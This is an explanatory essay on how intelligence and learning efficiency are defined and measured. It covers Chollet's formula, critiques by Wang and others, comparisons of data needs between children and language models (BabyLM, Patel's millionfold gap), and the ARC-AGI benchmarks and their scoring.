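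- **Objects** hold together, don't appear or vanish suddenly, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Numbers**, if small, are things we can compare, add and subtract.
- **Geometry** includes distance, direction, and being inside or outside something.

He expects the true list to be short. Evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, and it can encode only facts about the world that matter for survival and stay the same for a very long time. Most of this information should therefore be old enough for other primates to share.

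Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around these four systems. A test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, a shape may slide until it touches another, or the answer may be the shape that appears most often. Chollet left out words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what those mean.

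Chollet doesn't want to control for inborn ways of learning, such as an expectation that the world has parts made of smaller parts, because he argues that they are the intelligence the test is supposed to measure. But his formula controls for them anyway, since $P$ includes everything in the initial system that helps produce the solution. Chollet concedes that the boundary between inborn knowledge and inborn ways of learning is partly subjective. For instance, the brain's navigation machinery could count as knowledge about space or as a way of learning about it.

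Chollet's case for restricting the scope to human-like tasks begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can therefore be good only relative to some range of problems. People, for example, are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, so we could calculate a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. He chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. In the formula, tasks that don't matter to people get an $\omega_T$ of zero.

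### Can anyone calculate the score?

No one can calculate Chollet's measure exactly. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a programmer's blog post, objects that the definition depends on the shortest of all possible solutions, which nobody can find. The same obstacle makes universal intelligence uncomputable, but in one respect it is worse here. A search for short programs gives an overestimate of $H$, but $P$ and $G$ depend on the ratio of two such lengths, and if both are overestimates, the ratio could be too high or too low. The choice of reference machine matters less here than in Legg and Hutter's formula. An extra 30 bits would greatly change the weights in their formula, but would change a share of a 1,000-bit solution by only a few percentage points.

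Chollet thinks computable approximations of the formula could still guide research. He also thinks the formula is useful without them because it shows what a fair comparison requires. The systems should face the same range of tasks, have similar priors, and be able to reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. This ranks the systems without scoring them, which is enough for many purposes.

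Chollet acknowledges that ARC doesn't quantify generalisation difficulty, either for single tasks or for the whole test. He proposed estimating it from how well people do on each task and comparing the result with an approximation of $G$. A mismatch would be evidence against the formula.

Priors are harder to measure in pretrained models. To find GPT-6 Astra's prior for an unfamiliar game, someone would have to work out how much the model's weights shorten the game's solution. A list of its training documents wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show what the model retained or how the model could use what it retained.

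The score also depends heavily on whether pretraining counts as a prior or as experience. $P$ can't exceed 1 however wasteful the training was, but $E$ has no upper limit, because information that the network is slow to absorb counts many times over. Treating pretraining as a prior therefore hides the inefficiency Chollet wanted to expose.

His paper has a strict rule that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes shouldn't take it. Taken literally, this would exclude every large language model from ARC. A more lenient reading allows extra knowledge if it is irrelevant to the tasks. The adults who take the test have also seen many puzzles before. Keeping the test tasks secret helps by stopping developers from building in the answers, but it can't remove a model's broad knowledge of grids, games and programming, and nobody knows how much that knowledge contributes to the solutions.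 I think this is the definition's most serious weakness in practice, since it affects nearly all the systems that people now want to measure.

Another objection in the blog post is that human minds may not work with "priors" at all, and that the term is an awkward summary of what someone believes. Chollet's definition can still apply in that case, because it only requires that the learner's initial state make the solution shorter to describe, not that the mind contain a separate list of assumptions.

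### Fast starts and low ceilings

Chen objects that people don't learn at a constant rate. One student may learn quickly and slow down after reaching 90%, while another starts slowly but learns faster than the first beyond that point. Which of them counts as more intelligent then depends on where the test stops.

Suppose a fast learner needs half as much prior knowledge and experience as a slow one, but its skill never rises above 60 out of 100, while the slow learner can reach 95. With a skill threshold of 50 and equal generalisation difficulty, the fast learner scores twice as high, but with a threshold of 90 it scores zero. Chollet has a second version of the formula that uses each learner's best achievable skill. If the other quantities stay the same, the fast learner scores higher under this version, with 60 ÷ 1 = 60 against 95 ÷ 2 = 47.5. An evaluator who thought expert skill was worth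 twice as much would double the slow learner's score to 95, which reverses the order.

Chollet treats the maximum achievable skill, which he calls potential, as a separate property. He thinks it is meaningless to compare the efficiency of two systems that end up at vastly different skill levels, so the skill threshold should be one that both can reach. This is reasonable, but it makes a claim about learning efficiency incomplete without the threshold. Someone who wants an AI system to do original research may also care much more about its potential than about how quickly it reaches a modest skill level.

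Chen's other example is that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula strengthens this implication because it gives adults less credit when prior knowledge helps them learn quickly. Chollet is trying to measure something close to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Psychologists find that this ability declines during adulthood, which supports him, but it rises during childhood, so the example still counts against his definition as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

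Some of Chen's criticisms don't apply to Chollet's definition. He says Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, but the formula gives a lower score to systems that need more data. He also argues that AI would count as far more intelligent than people because it can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, but Chollet doesn't measure how much time learning takes.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the more moderate position that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but probably not the whole of it. Chollet might not disagree, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that he means his to be useful for research.

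### Adaptation without a human yardstick

Chollet wants to benchmark AI against people while admitting that human intelligence is highly specialised. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that it is a contradiction to call such an intelligence "general". They point out that it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, so people are good at chess only by human standards. They think we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

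Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Chollet's view of the facts is similar, so he disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues mainly about the word "general" and about what standard to measure intelligence against.

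They propose to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress towards it by how fast a system acquires new skills. This deals with the problem of low ceilings, since a learner that stops improving below human level doesn't qualify.

Unlike Chollet, they do not adjust for priors. In the earlier example, the card player has 200 bits left to learn and the novice has 800. If both learn at the same rate, the card player finishes first and counts as more adaptable, which reverses Chollet's ranking. Developers could therefore make a system look adaptable by preparing it for the kind of task in the test.

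Learning speed can be measured in real time or in game time, so a measure of it must also state which it uses. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of self-play and large-scale simulation as ways to surpass people, and these methods can fit an enormous amount of practice into a short time. OpenAI Five, for example, practised far faster than people can play. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that it still learned very slowly in game time, since professional players had spent a few years on the game at most.

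Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. They argue that adaptation speed gives a clear metric, but measuring it still requires choosing which tasks a system should adapt to. They limit these to tasks with "utility" but don't define the term, so they face the same choice as Chollet does with $\omega_T$.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to change its own parameters, structure and way of learning to suit a problem. It tracks progress by how few settings a person still has to choose. The paper acknowledges that developers could game this measure by choosing a setting once and building it in as a constant. The constant would then be a human-chosen prior that the measure doesn't count.

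### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has defended another definition based on adaptation since the 1990s. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited processing power and memory, must handle new tasks at any moment and under time pressure, and can't restrict the content of those tasks. It can't rely on a procedure that guarantees the right answer, because it often doesn't have one or lacks the resources to run it. Wang considers a fixed ability, such as an instinct or an ordinary computer program, the opposite of intelligence, even if that ability is very good.

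This definition includes time pressure, while Chollet's formula leaves out time, computation, energy and risk. Chollet says all four could be added. He also suggests that learning from less information often saves energy and reduces risk. This is plausible for an animal that has to go out and gather its experience, but less reliable for a computer, which can use a lot of energy processing a few examples.

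Wang also counts the attempt to adapt, whatever its result. A system that changes its behaviour sensibly in response to experience has still adapted, even if the world then changes and it does worse. Chollet's formula gives no credit to a learner that doesn't reach the threshold. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving task success a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, to bring it closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. This seems right to me, since we would hesitate to call an animal intelligent if it kept adjusting its behaviour sensibly but never got better at finding food.

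In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) turns the idea into a measure. A system's skill is its problem-solving score at time $t$, $S(t)$, and its intelligence is the rate at which that score changes, $S'(t)$. An ordinary program has a rate of zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, while a system intelligent in Wang's sense keeps improving at a roughly steady rate.

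We can apply Wang's measure to the card game if we assume that skill is proportional to the share of the solution a learner has. Over the same lessons, the novice goes from 20% to 100% and the card player from 80% to 100%, so the novice improves four times as fast, the same ratio as in Chollet's formula. Wang's measure is much easier to apply because it needs only repeated tests and a clock. But it assumes that each point is equally hard to gain, and going from 80% to 90% may well be harder than going from 20% to 30%.

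Wang agrees with Chollet that tests should measure how systems acquire skills, but he considers ARC too specific because it depends entirely on vision. A robot with very different senses could be highly intelligent and still do badly on it. He also expects that some pairs of systems will be impossible to rank by intelligence, since one may adapt better in some environments and the other elsewhere. Chollet's formula produces a ranking by averaging over tasks, but the ranking then depends on how much the evaluator values each task.

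## Sample efficiency: how much data people and machines need to learn

Sample efficiency measures only how much data a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill. It leaves out priors, which makes it cruder than Chollet's measure but much easier to apply.

A learning curve plots skill against the amount of data. If $q(n)$ is a learner's skill after $n$ examples, the number it needs for skill level $s$ is

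$$n(s) = \min\{n : q(n) \ge s\}$$

A learner that needs half as many examples as another to reach a given level of performance is twice as sample-efficient at that level. The order can reverse at another level, because learning curves can cross. Suppose learner A has to multiply its data by sixteen to halve its error rate, while learner B starts more slowly but only has to multiply its data by four. If those rates hold, B will overtake A once both have enough data.

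| Error rate | Examples A needs | Examples B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 256,000 | 64,000 |
| 5% | 4,096,000 | 256,000 |

At a 40% error rate A is four times as efficient as B, and at 5% B is sixteen times as efficient as A.

Something similar happens with real language models. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives grammar scores for two designs, ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT. After training on 10 million words, ELC-BERT scored 0.80 and GPT-BERT 0.71. With 100 million words, they scored 0.85 and 0.86. The two designs learned from different collections of text, which may explain some of the difference. But which one looks like the better learner depends on the target score, since ELC-BERT needed less data to reach 0.80 and only GPT-BERT reached 0.86.

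The best-known claims that people learn a thousand or a million times more efficiently than AI specify neither a skill nor a level.

### Words heard and words read

The usual comparison is between the number of words a child hears and the number a model trains on. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on small amounts of text, uses a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. That may be too high. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites recordings in which young children heard a few million adult words a year, which would come to tens of millions by age 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel includes reading and assumes 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million words by adulthood.

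DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 34 trillion words at a typical three-quarters of a word per token.

| Human learner | Words so far | Model's words for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to speak in sentences | 10–30 million | 1.1–3.4 million |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 340,000 |
| 18-year-old, at Patel's rate | 200 million | 170,000 |

The ratios compare how much language each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same skill. Every row uses the same model, although an 18-year-old can do far more with language than a toddler. The model also learned programming, law, medicine and many languages from its training text.

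These ratios also depend on how much data companies choose to train on. BabyLM's example is Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, which was trained on 1.4 trillion words by BabyLM's count, well over 10,000 for each word a 13-year-old has heard. In the four years since, training corpora have grown about thirtyfold, which raised the ratio by the same factor even though models didn't become thirty times worse at learning.

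### Models that hear what a child hears

A better comparison is to give a machine the same input as a child and see what it learns. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reported in August that infants learn language far more efficiently than chatbots. The report is based on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, not on a new experiment. In one of the interviews, Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, gave the figure of 10 to 30 million words for a toddler. He added that OpenAI's GPT-2 becomes a "nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words.

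In an experiment published in *Science* in November, models had a harder start but did much better. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes it in the Russian science magazine N+1. Uri Hasson's group at Princeton University trained a separate model on recordings of the speech around each of eight children during their first thousand days, without building in any knowledge of language. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what came next. The group fed in the recordings day by day in their original order, and repeated each day's material at the end of that day to imitate what memory does during sleep.

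The models took about one simulated year to recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost exactly the children's pace. Models trained on only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the nightly review did poorly even with plenty of input.

At this level of this narrow skill, a machine needs about as much data as a child. A model trained only on sound can learn that "ball" is a word and what tends to follow it, but it can't connect the word with a ball. An earlier experiment addressed that connection by training a model on footage from a camera on one child's head. According to Science News' *How do babies learn words*, this model matched a word to the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had trouble with "hand" because most of the images paired with the word came from a beach, and it confused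 hands with sand. Both experiments show that a learner can get this far from a child's input without inborn knowledge of language, but they don't show that children learn the same way.

### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM tests a broader set of skills. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest round, which has one track for models that train on up to 100 million words and another with a limit of 10 million. Models may go over their text up to ten times. Corpus size and total exposure are therefore separate limits, and a model in the larger track may see a billion words in all (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). That is about ten times what a 13-year-old has heard. The organisers introduced the limit on repetition in 2025, partly because children don't learn language by going over the same text dozens or hundreds of times.

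The standard corpus for 2025 had about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The rest was adult conversation. Entrants could also assemble their own corpus.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words scored close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Text beyond the first 100 million words therefore adds very little to this kind of grammatical knowledge. The result also holds in other languages. In a multilingual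 track that opened in 2026, the best grammar scores by May were 81% in English, 82% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

The models learn very little about the world. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about things such as objects and social situations, the 2025 entries scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.5%, the highest EWoK score at the time in the 100-million-word track for 2026. A 13-year-old finds such questions easy, but has also seen and handled the objects they are about.

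The 2025 models also fell short of people on reading comprehension and similar tasks, even after extra training on each task. In a separate test of whether a model notices uninformative or irrelevant replies, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. The organisers tried replacing the extra training with instructions in the prompt, but the models couldn't learn reliably that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The ability that most resembles quick human learning therefore seems to need far more language than a child hears, at least with current methods.

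Scores also improve less evenly with more text than a single ratio suggests. In 2025 the best average on the language tasks was 63.0 with 100 million words and 58.3 with 10 million, so ten times as much text added about five points. But on a test of forming the past tense of invented verbs, scores didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to climb. Someone who stopped training at 10 million words would have concluded that the models couldn't learn to do this.

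A model can also match a child's score without learning the way children do. The 2026 BabyLM competition checks whether models learn words in the same order as children. The official GPT-2 baseline had a small negative correlation, so it tended slightly to learn earlier the words that children learn later. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from BabyLM's first round that models can learn robust general rules from a human amount of text, but that their methods don't plausibly explain how humans learn.

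### The case for a millionfold gap

Patel thinks that people and current AI systems differ so much in sample efficiency that they must learn in fundamentally different ways. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with 200 million for a person, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 for 100 trillion, and a million for 200 trillion.

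Patel finds the same gap in physical skills. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if the sixteen years before that count as part of the teenager's training.

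His next premise is that teaching a pretrained model each further skill takes hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking schemes. Companies even advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

He considers three explanations for the gap: evolution served as our pretraining, our senses supply much more data than words do, and bigger models would need less data. He argues that even together they don't fully explain the gap, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

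### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. People who learn to drive in thirty hours have already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what others will do, so the driving lessons correspond to a short final stage of training.

The ratio depends heavily on whether a teenager's learning is counted from birth or from the first driving lesson. The essay puts Waymo's driving on public roads at about 200 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, or 400,000 times a teenager's 20 hours of lessons. Counting all sixteen years of waking life, about 93,000 hours, lowers the ratio to about 90. Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. Patel's estimate therefore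 fits Tesla if all those miles count as training data, but it is too high for Waymo's road miles. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio if they were counted.

People rely heavily on earlier learning when they learn a new task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like ladders, spikes or keys. When they hid the main visual cues all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became nearly random. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a learning program that had never used them. The time people took to finish the original game therefore reflects what they had already learned as much as how fast they learn.

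Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning methods for AI safety, accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's whole record is unfair. He proposes instead letting an AI system spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then giving it 30 hours in a car. Byrnes argues that no known general learning method would produce a competent driver this way, because if one did, companies would have used it instead of their far more laborious approach. The essay's author replies that a much larger version of an existing method might succeed with about two years of varied driving experience, and puts the probability at about 60%. The author thinks part of the obstacle is that a Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, so the model that drives the car has to be tiny compared with a brain. That explains why a small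 model needs more data, but large models without this limit haven't passed Byrnes's test either. His objection therefore still stands, although counting people's childhood experience makes the gap much smaller.

### How much a genome can hold

The data that evolution contributes to human learning is harder to count than the data a child takes in. Patel argues that the human genome is too small to contain a pretrained mind. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each of its three billion letters. But there are only four kinds of letter, so each needs only two bits, and the total is at most 750 megabytes. The LessWrong essay puts the number of connections in the brain at about 150 trillion. Even if the entire genome described only these connections, it would have one bit for every 25,000 of them. By contrast, Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights,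 which at one byte each would take up as much space as nearly 7,000 genomes.

So evolution can't have supplied anything like the contents of a pretrained model, but it could have supplied the brain's general layout, its learning rules, and drives such as curiosity and hunger. All of these may have short descriptions, and even something with a short description can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Curiosity, for instance, makes a learner seek out what it doesn't yet know, and adding rewards for novelty helped game-playing programs beat the standard human score on games where earlier programs had failed.

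The essay is right that evolution took an immense amount of experience to find these few hundred megabytes, since every ancestor's life was in effect one trial. Whether to count that experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. A newborn doesn't have to repeat it, so the genome is evidence that a compact starting point is enough for learning from a childhood's worth of data, which supports Patel. But it doesn't follow that researchers can find an equally good starting point with few resources.

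### Words, bits or trials

Children also see, hear and touch the world while they learn to speak. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain about 57 times as much data as a large text corpus contains. The LessWrong essay corrects the calculation. LeCun had allowed 10 bytes a second for each fibre of the optic nerve, while measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits. With a million fibres in each eye and a large overlap between the two eyes, this gives

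$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8\ \text{s}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

by the age of twelve. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, has $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits. By this count the child has had about fifteen times more data than the model, and the gap has changed direction.

Patel and Byrnes both object that people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. By Byrnes's rough estimate, vision accounts for over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. If that is right, a blind twelve-year-old has had only about a seventh as much data as the model. According to the essay, the other senses might supply as much data as vision does, in which case a blind child would still have had much more than the model. Either way, the difference in bits is far less than a millionfold. But the example shows that people don't need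 a huge quantity of visual data to be intelligent. Much of that data is also redundant. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour, for example, receives millions of bits a second and learns almost nothing.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if the senses are included. The 45 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's model are hundreds to a few thousand times as many. He then sets this estimate aside because of blind and deaf people, and points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is a fair reason to think fewer words are enough, but a weaker reason to leave out all other experience, because a deaf child still watches people, handles objects and finds out what happens next.

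Counting in words also has problems, because the number of tokens per word depends on how a program splits the text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) reports 1.95 tokens per word in BabyLM's text with a small token vocabulary, about 50% more than a large model would typically use. An error of that size hardly affects a ratio of 300,000, but it could change the result of a comparison between two small models.

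For games and robots, data is usually counted in trials or hours of practice. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, gets about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 of the games. On Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards and a lot to explore, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. The program needs so little play because it learns a model of each game, uses it to try out possible moves, and learns from past games repeatedly.

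Byrnes argues that this internal practice should count when we compare machines with people. He would still count the 40 million games that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, played against itself, even if he learned that it could have managed with 100 real games. People also replay events in their heads, but they mostly stop paying attention to the world while they do so, and they have only one lifetime for both experience and replay. Counting only real trials makes sense for an engineer whose robot breaks every few hours, but Byrnes's total is more informative for comparing human and machine learning. By that count, a program that needs two hours of play may have had years of practice.

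### Trading computation for data

Patel's remaining counterargument concerns size. Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain has many more connections than any known model has weights. Chinchilla's developers found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, roughly follows

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If developers divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and data in the best way, the $N$ term equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the $D$ term. An infinitely large model has no $N$ term, so it can reach the same loss with less data, $D'$:

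$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The original values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, give a factor of about 8.5, and a later corrected fit gives about 7. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that model size can't explain a gap of a factor of thousands or millions.

But Patel assumes that developers divide their computation in this way, and many don't. They train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1, for example, has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that an infinitely large model would match the loss of a model with those figures using about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times fewer. This extrapolates the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, and the reduction is still much smaller than 100,000 times,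 but model size matters more than Patel allows.

Loss is also an odd way to measure human learning. According to the LessWrong essay, language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people can. If prediction is the skill being measured, no amount of data would bring people to the models' level. The formula can therefore compare models with each other, but not with people.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested ways to train models when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, starting from 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a human childhood. It combined repeated passes over the text, stronger penalties against memorising it, larger models, and ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained models. Extrapolated to unlimited computation, the combination needed 5.17 times less data than the standard method to reach the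 same loss. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but a single model one-eighth the size, trained to imitate the ensemble, kept 83% of its benefit.

Other methods create new training data. The LessWrong essay describes one by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of related documents in a corpus and trained a model to write one from the other. Adding the model's output to the training text gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that they got from twenty times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each with a hidden rule to work out, before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, and it did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text.

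Most of these gains require extra computation, and combining the methods doesn't necessarily multiply the gains. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM as a test bed because its rules limit the data and the number of passes over it, but not computation. Yet Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and scores in the two main tracks of 2025. Better training objectives and designs made more difference.

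### The cost of each added skill

Evolution, childhood and the senses help explain why pretraining takes so much data, but not why a pretrained model should need hundreds of experts to learn one more skill. As Patel points out, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *LittleLearner*. They trained models from scratch on 88 billion tokens of web text, after filtering out everything that American schools teach above the fifth grade. They then tried larger models, further training with rewards for correct answers, and examples in the prompt. All three improved performance on primary-school material, but none helped much with problems that needed more advanced knowledge. By the fifth grade, a child has heard perhaps a thousandth as many words as these models were trained on, and goes on to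 learn sixth-grade mathematics from a year of lessons. But the largest model had only 5 billion weights, and much larger ones are better at learning from examples and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

Company spending on experts is also poor evidence of how much data a model needs. A trained model can serve billions of sessions, so even a small improvement can justify buying more examples long after the model has reached the level of a competent beginner. Patel himself makes this point when he explains why inefficient training can be profitable. The hundreds of experts he mentions may be supplying data for a later stage of learning than a person reaches in a few weeks with a new programming language.

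Training methods also affect how much data a model needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the same techniques cut the data needed to improve an existing model's mathematical skill by a factor of 17.5, compared with simply continuing its pretraining. If ordinary methods waste that much data, part of what Patel observes comes from the industry's usual training methods rather than from a limit on what such models can learn. A direct test would be to teach a pretrained model and an educated adult the same unfamiliar skill and count how many examples or attempts each needed to reach the same standard.

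## Learning an unfamiliar task on the spot: ARC-AGI-3 and practice tests

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test because it counts how many moves people and AI systems each need to finish games they have never seen.

### The grid puzzles that came first

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used the kind of coloured grid puzzle that Chollet designed in 2019. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which takes more reasoning steps.

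Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger raised their scores only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to remarks by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. o3 was one of the first models to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had also trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

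ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and competitors reached the 85% needed for its grand prize in less than two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the final results from December 2026, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

Practice may explain a good part of the high scores. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with frontier models, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. The model still matched the numbers to the right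 colours in its reasoning, such as 3 to green.

### Games without rules or goals

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a 64-by-64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

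Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic kind of interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As with the grid puzzles, the designers relied only on core knowledge, this time including simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They also avoided conventions such as green for "go".

ARC-AGI-3's designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions put together. To guard against luck, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but made allowances for opening levels. Random play solves the opening level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

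ARC Prize then had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. Across 414 candidate games, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

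The final benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are easier than the rest. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

### Turning moves into a score

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of moves they took. The human baseline $h_l$ is the middle person's number of moves, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. If the AI system finishes level $l$ in $a_l$ moves, its score for the level is

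$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finishes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

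Suppose an AI system matches the human baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the next two, and never finishes the last.

| Level and weight | Human moves ÷ AI moves | Squared | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | unsolved | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4.75 out of 15, or 32%** |

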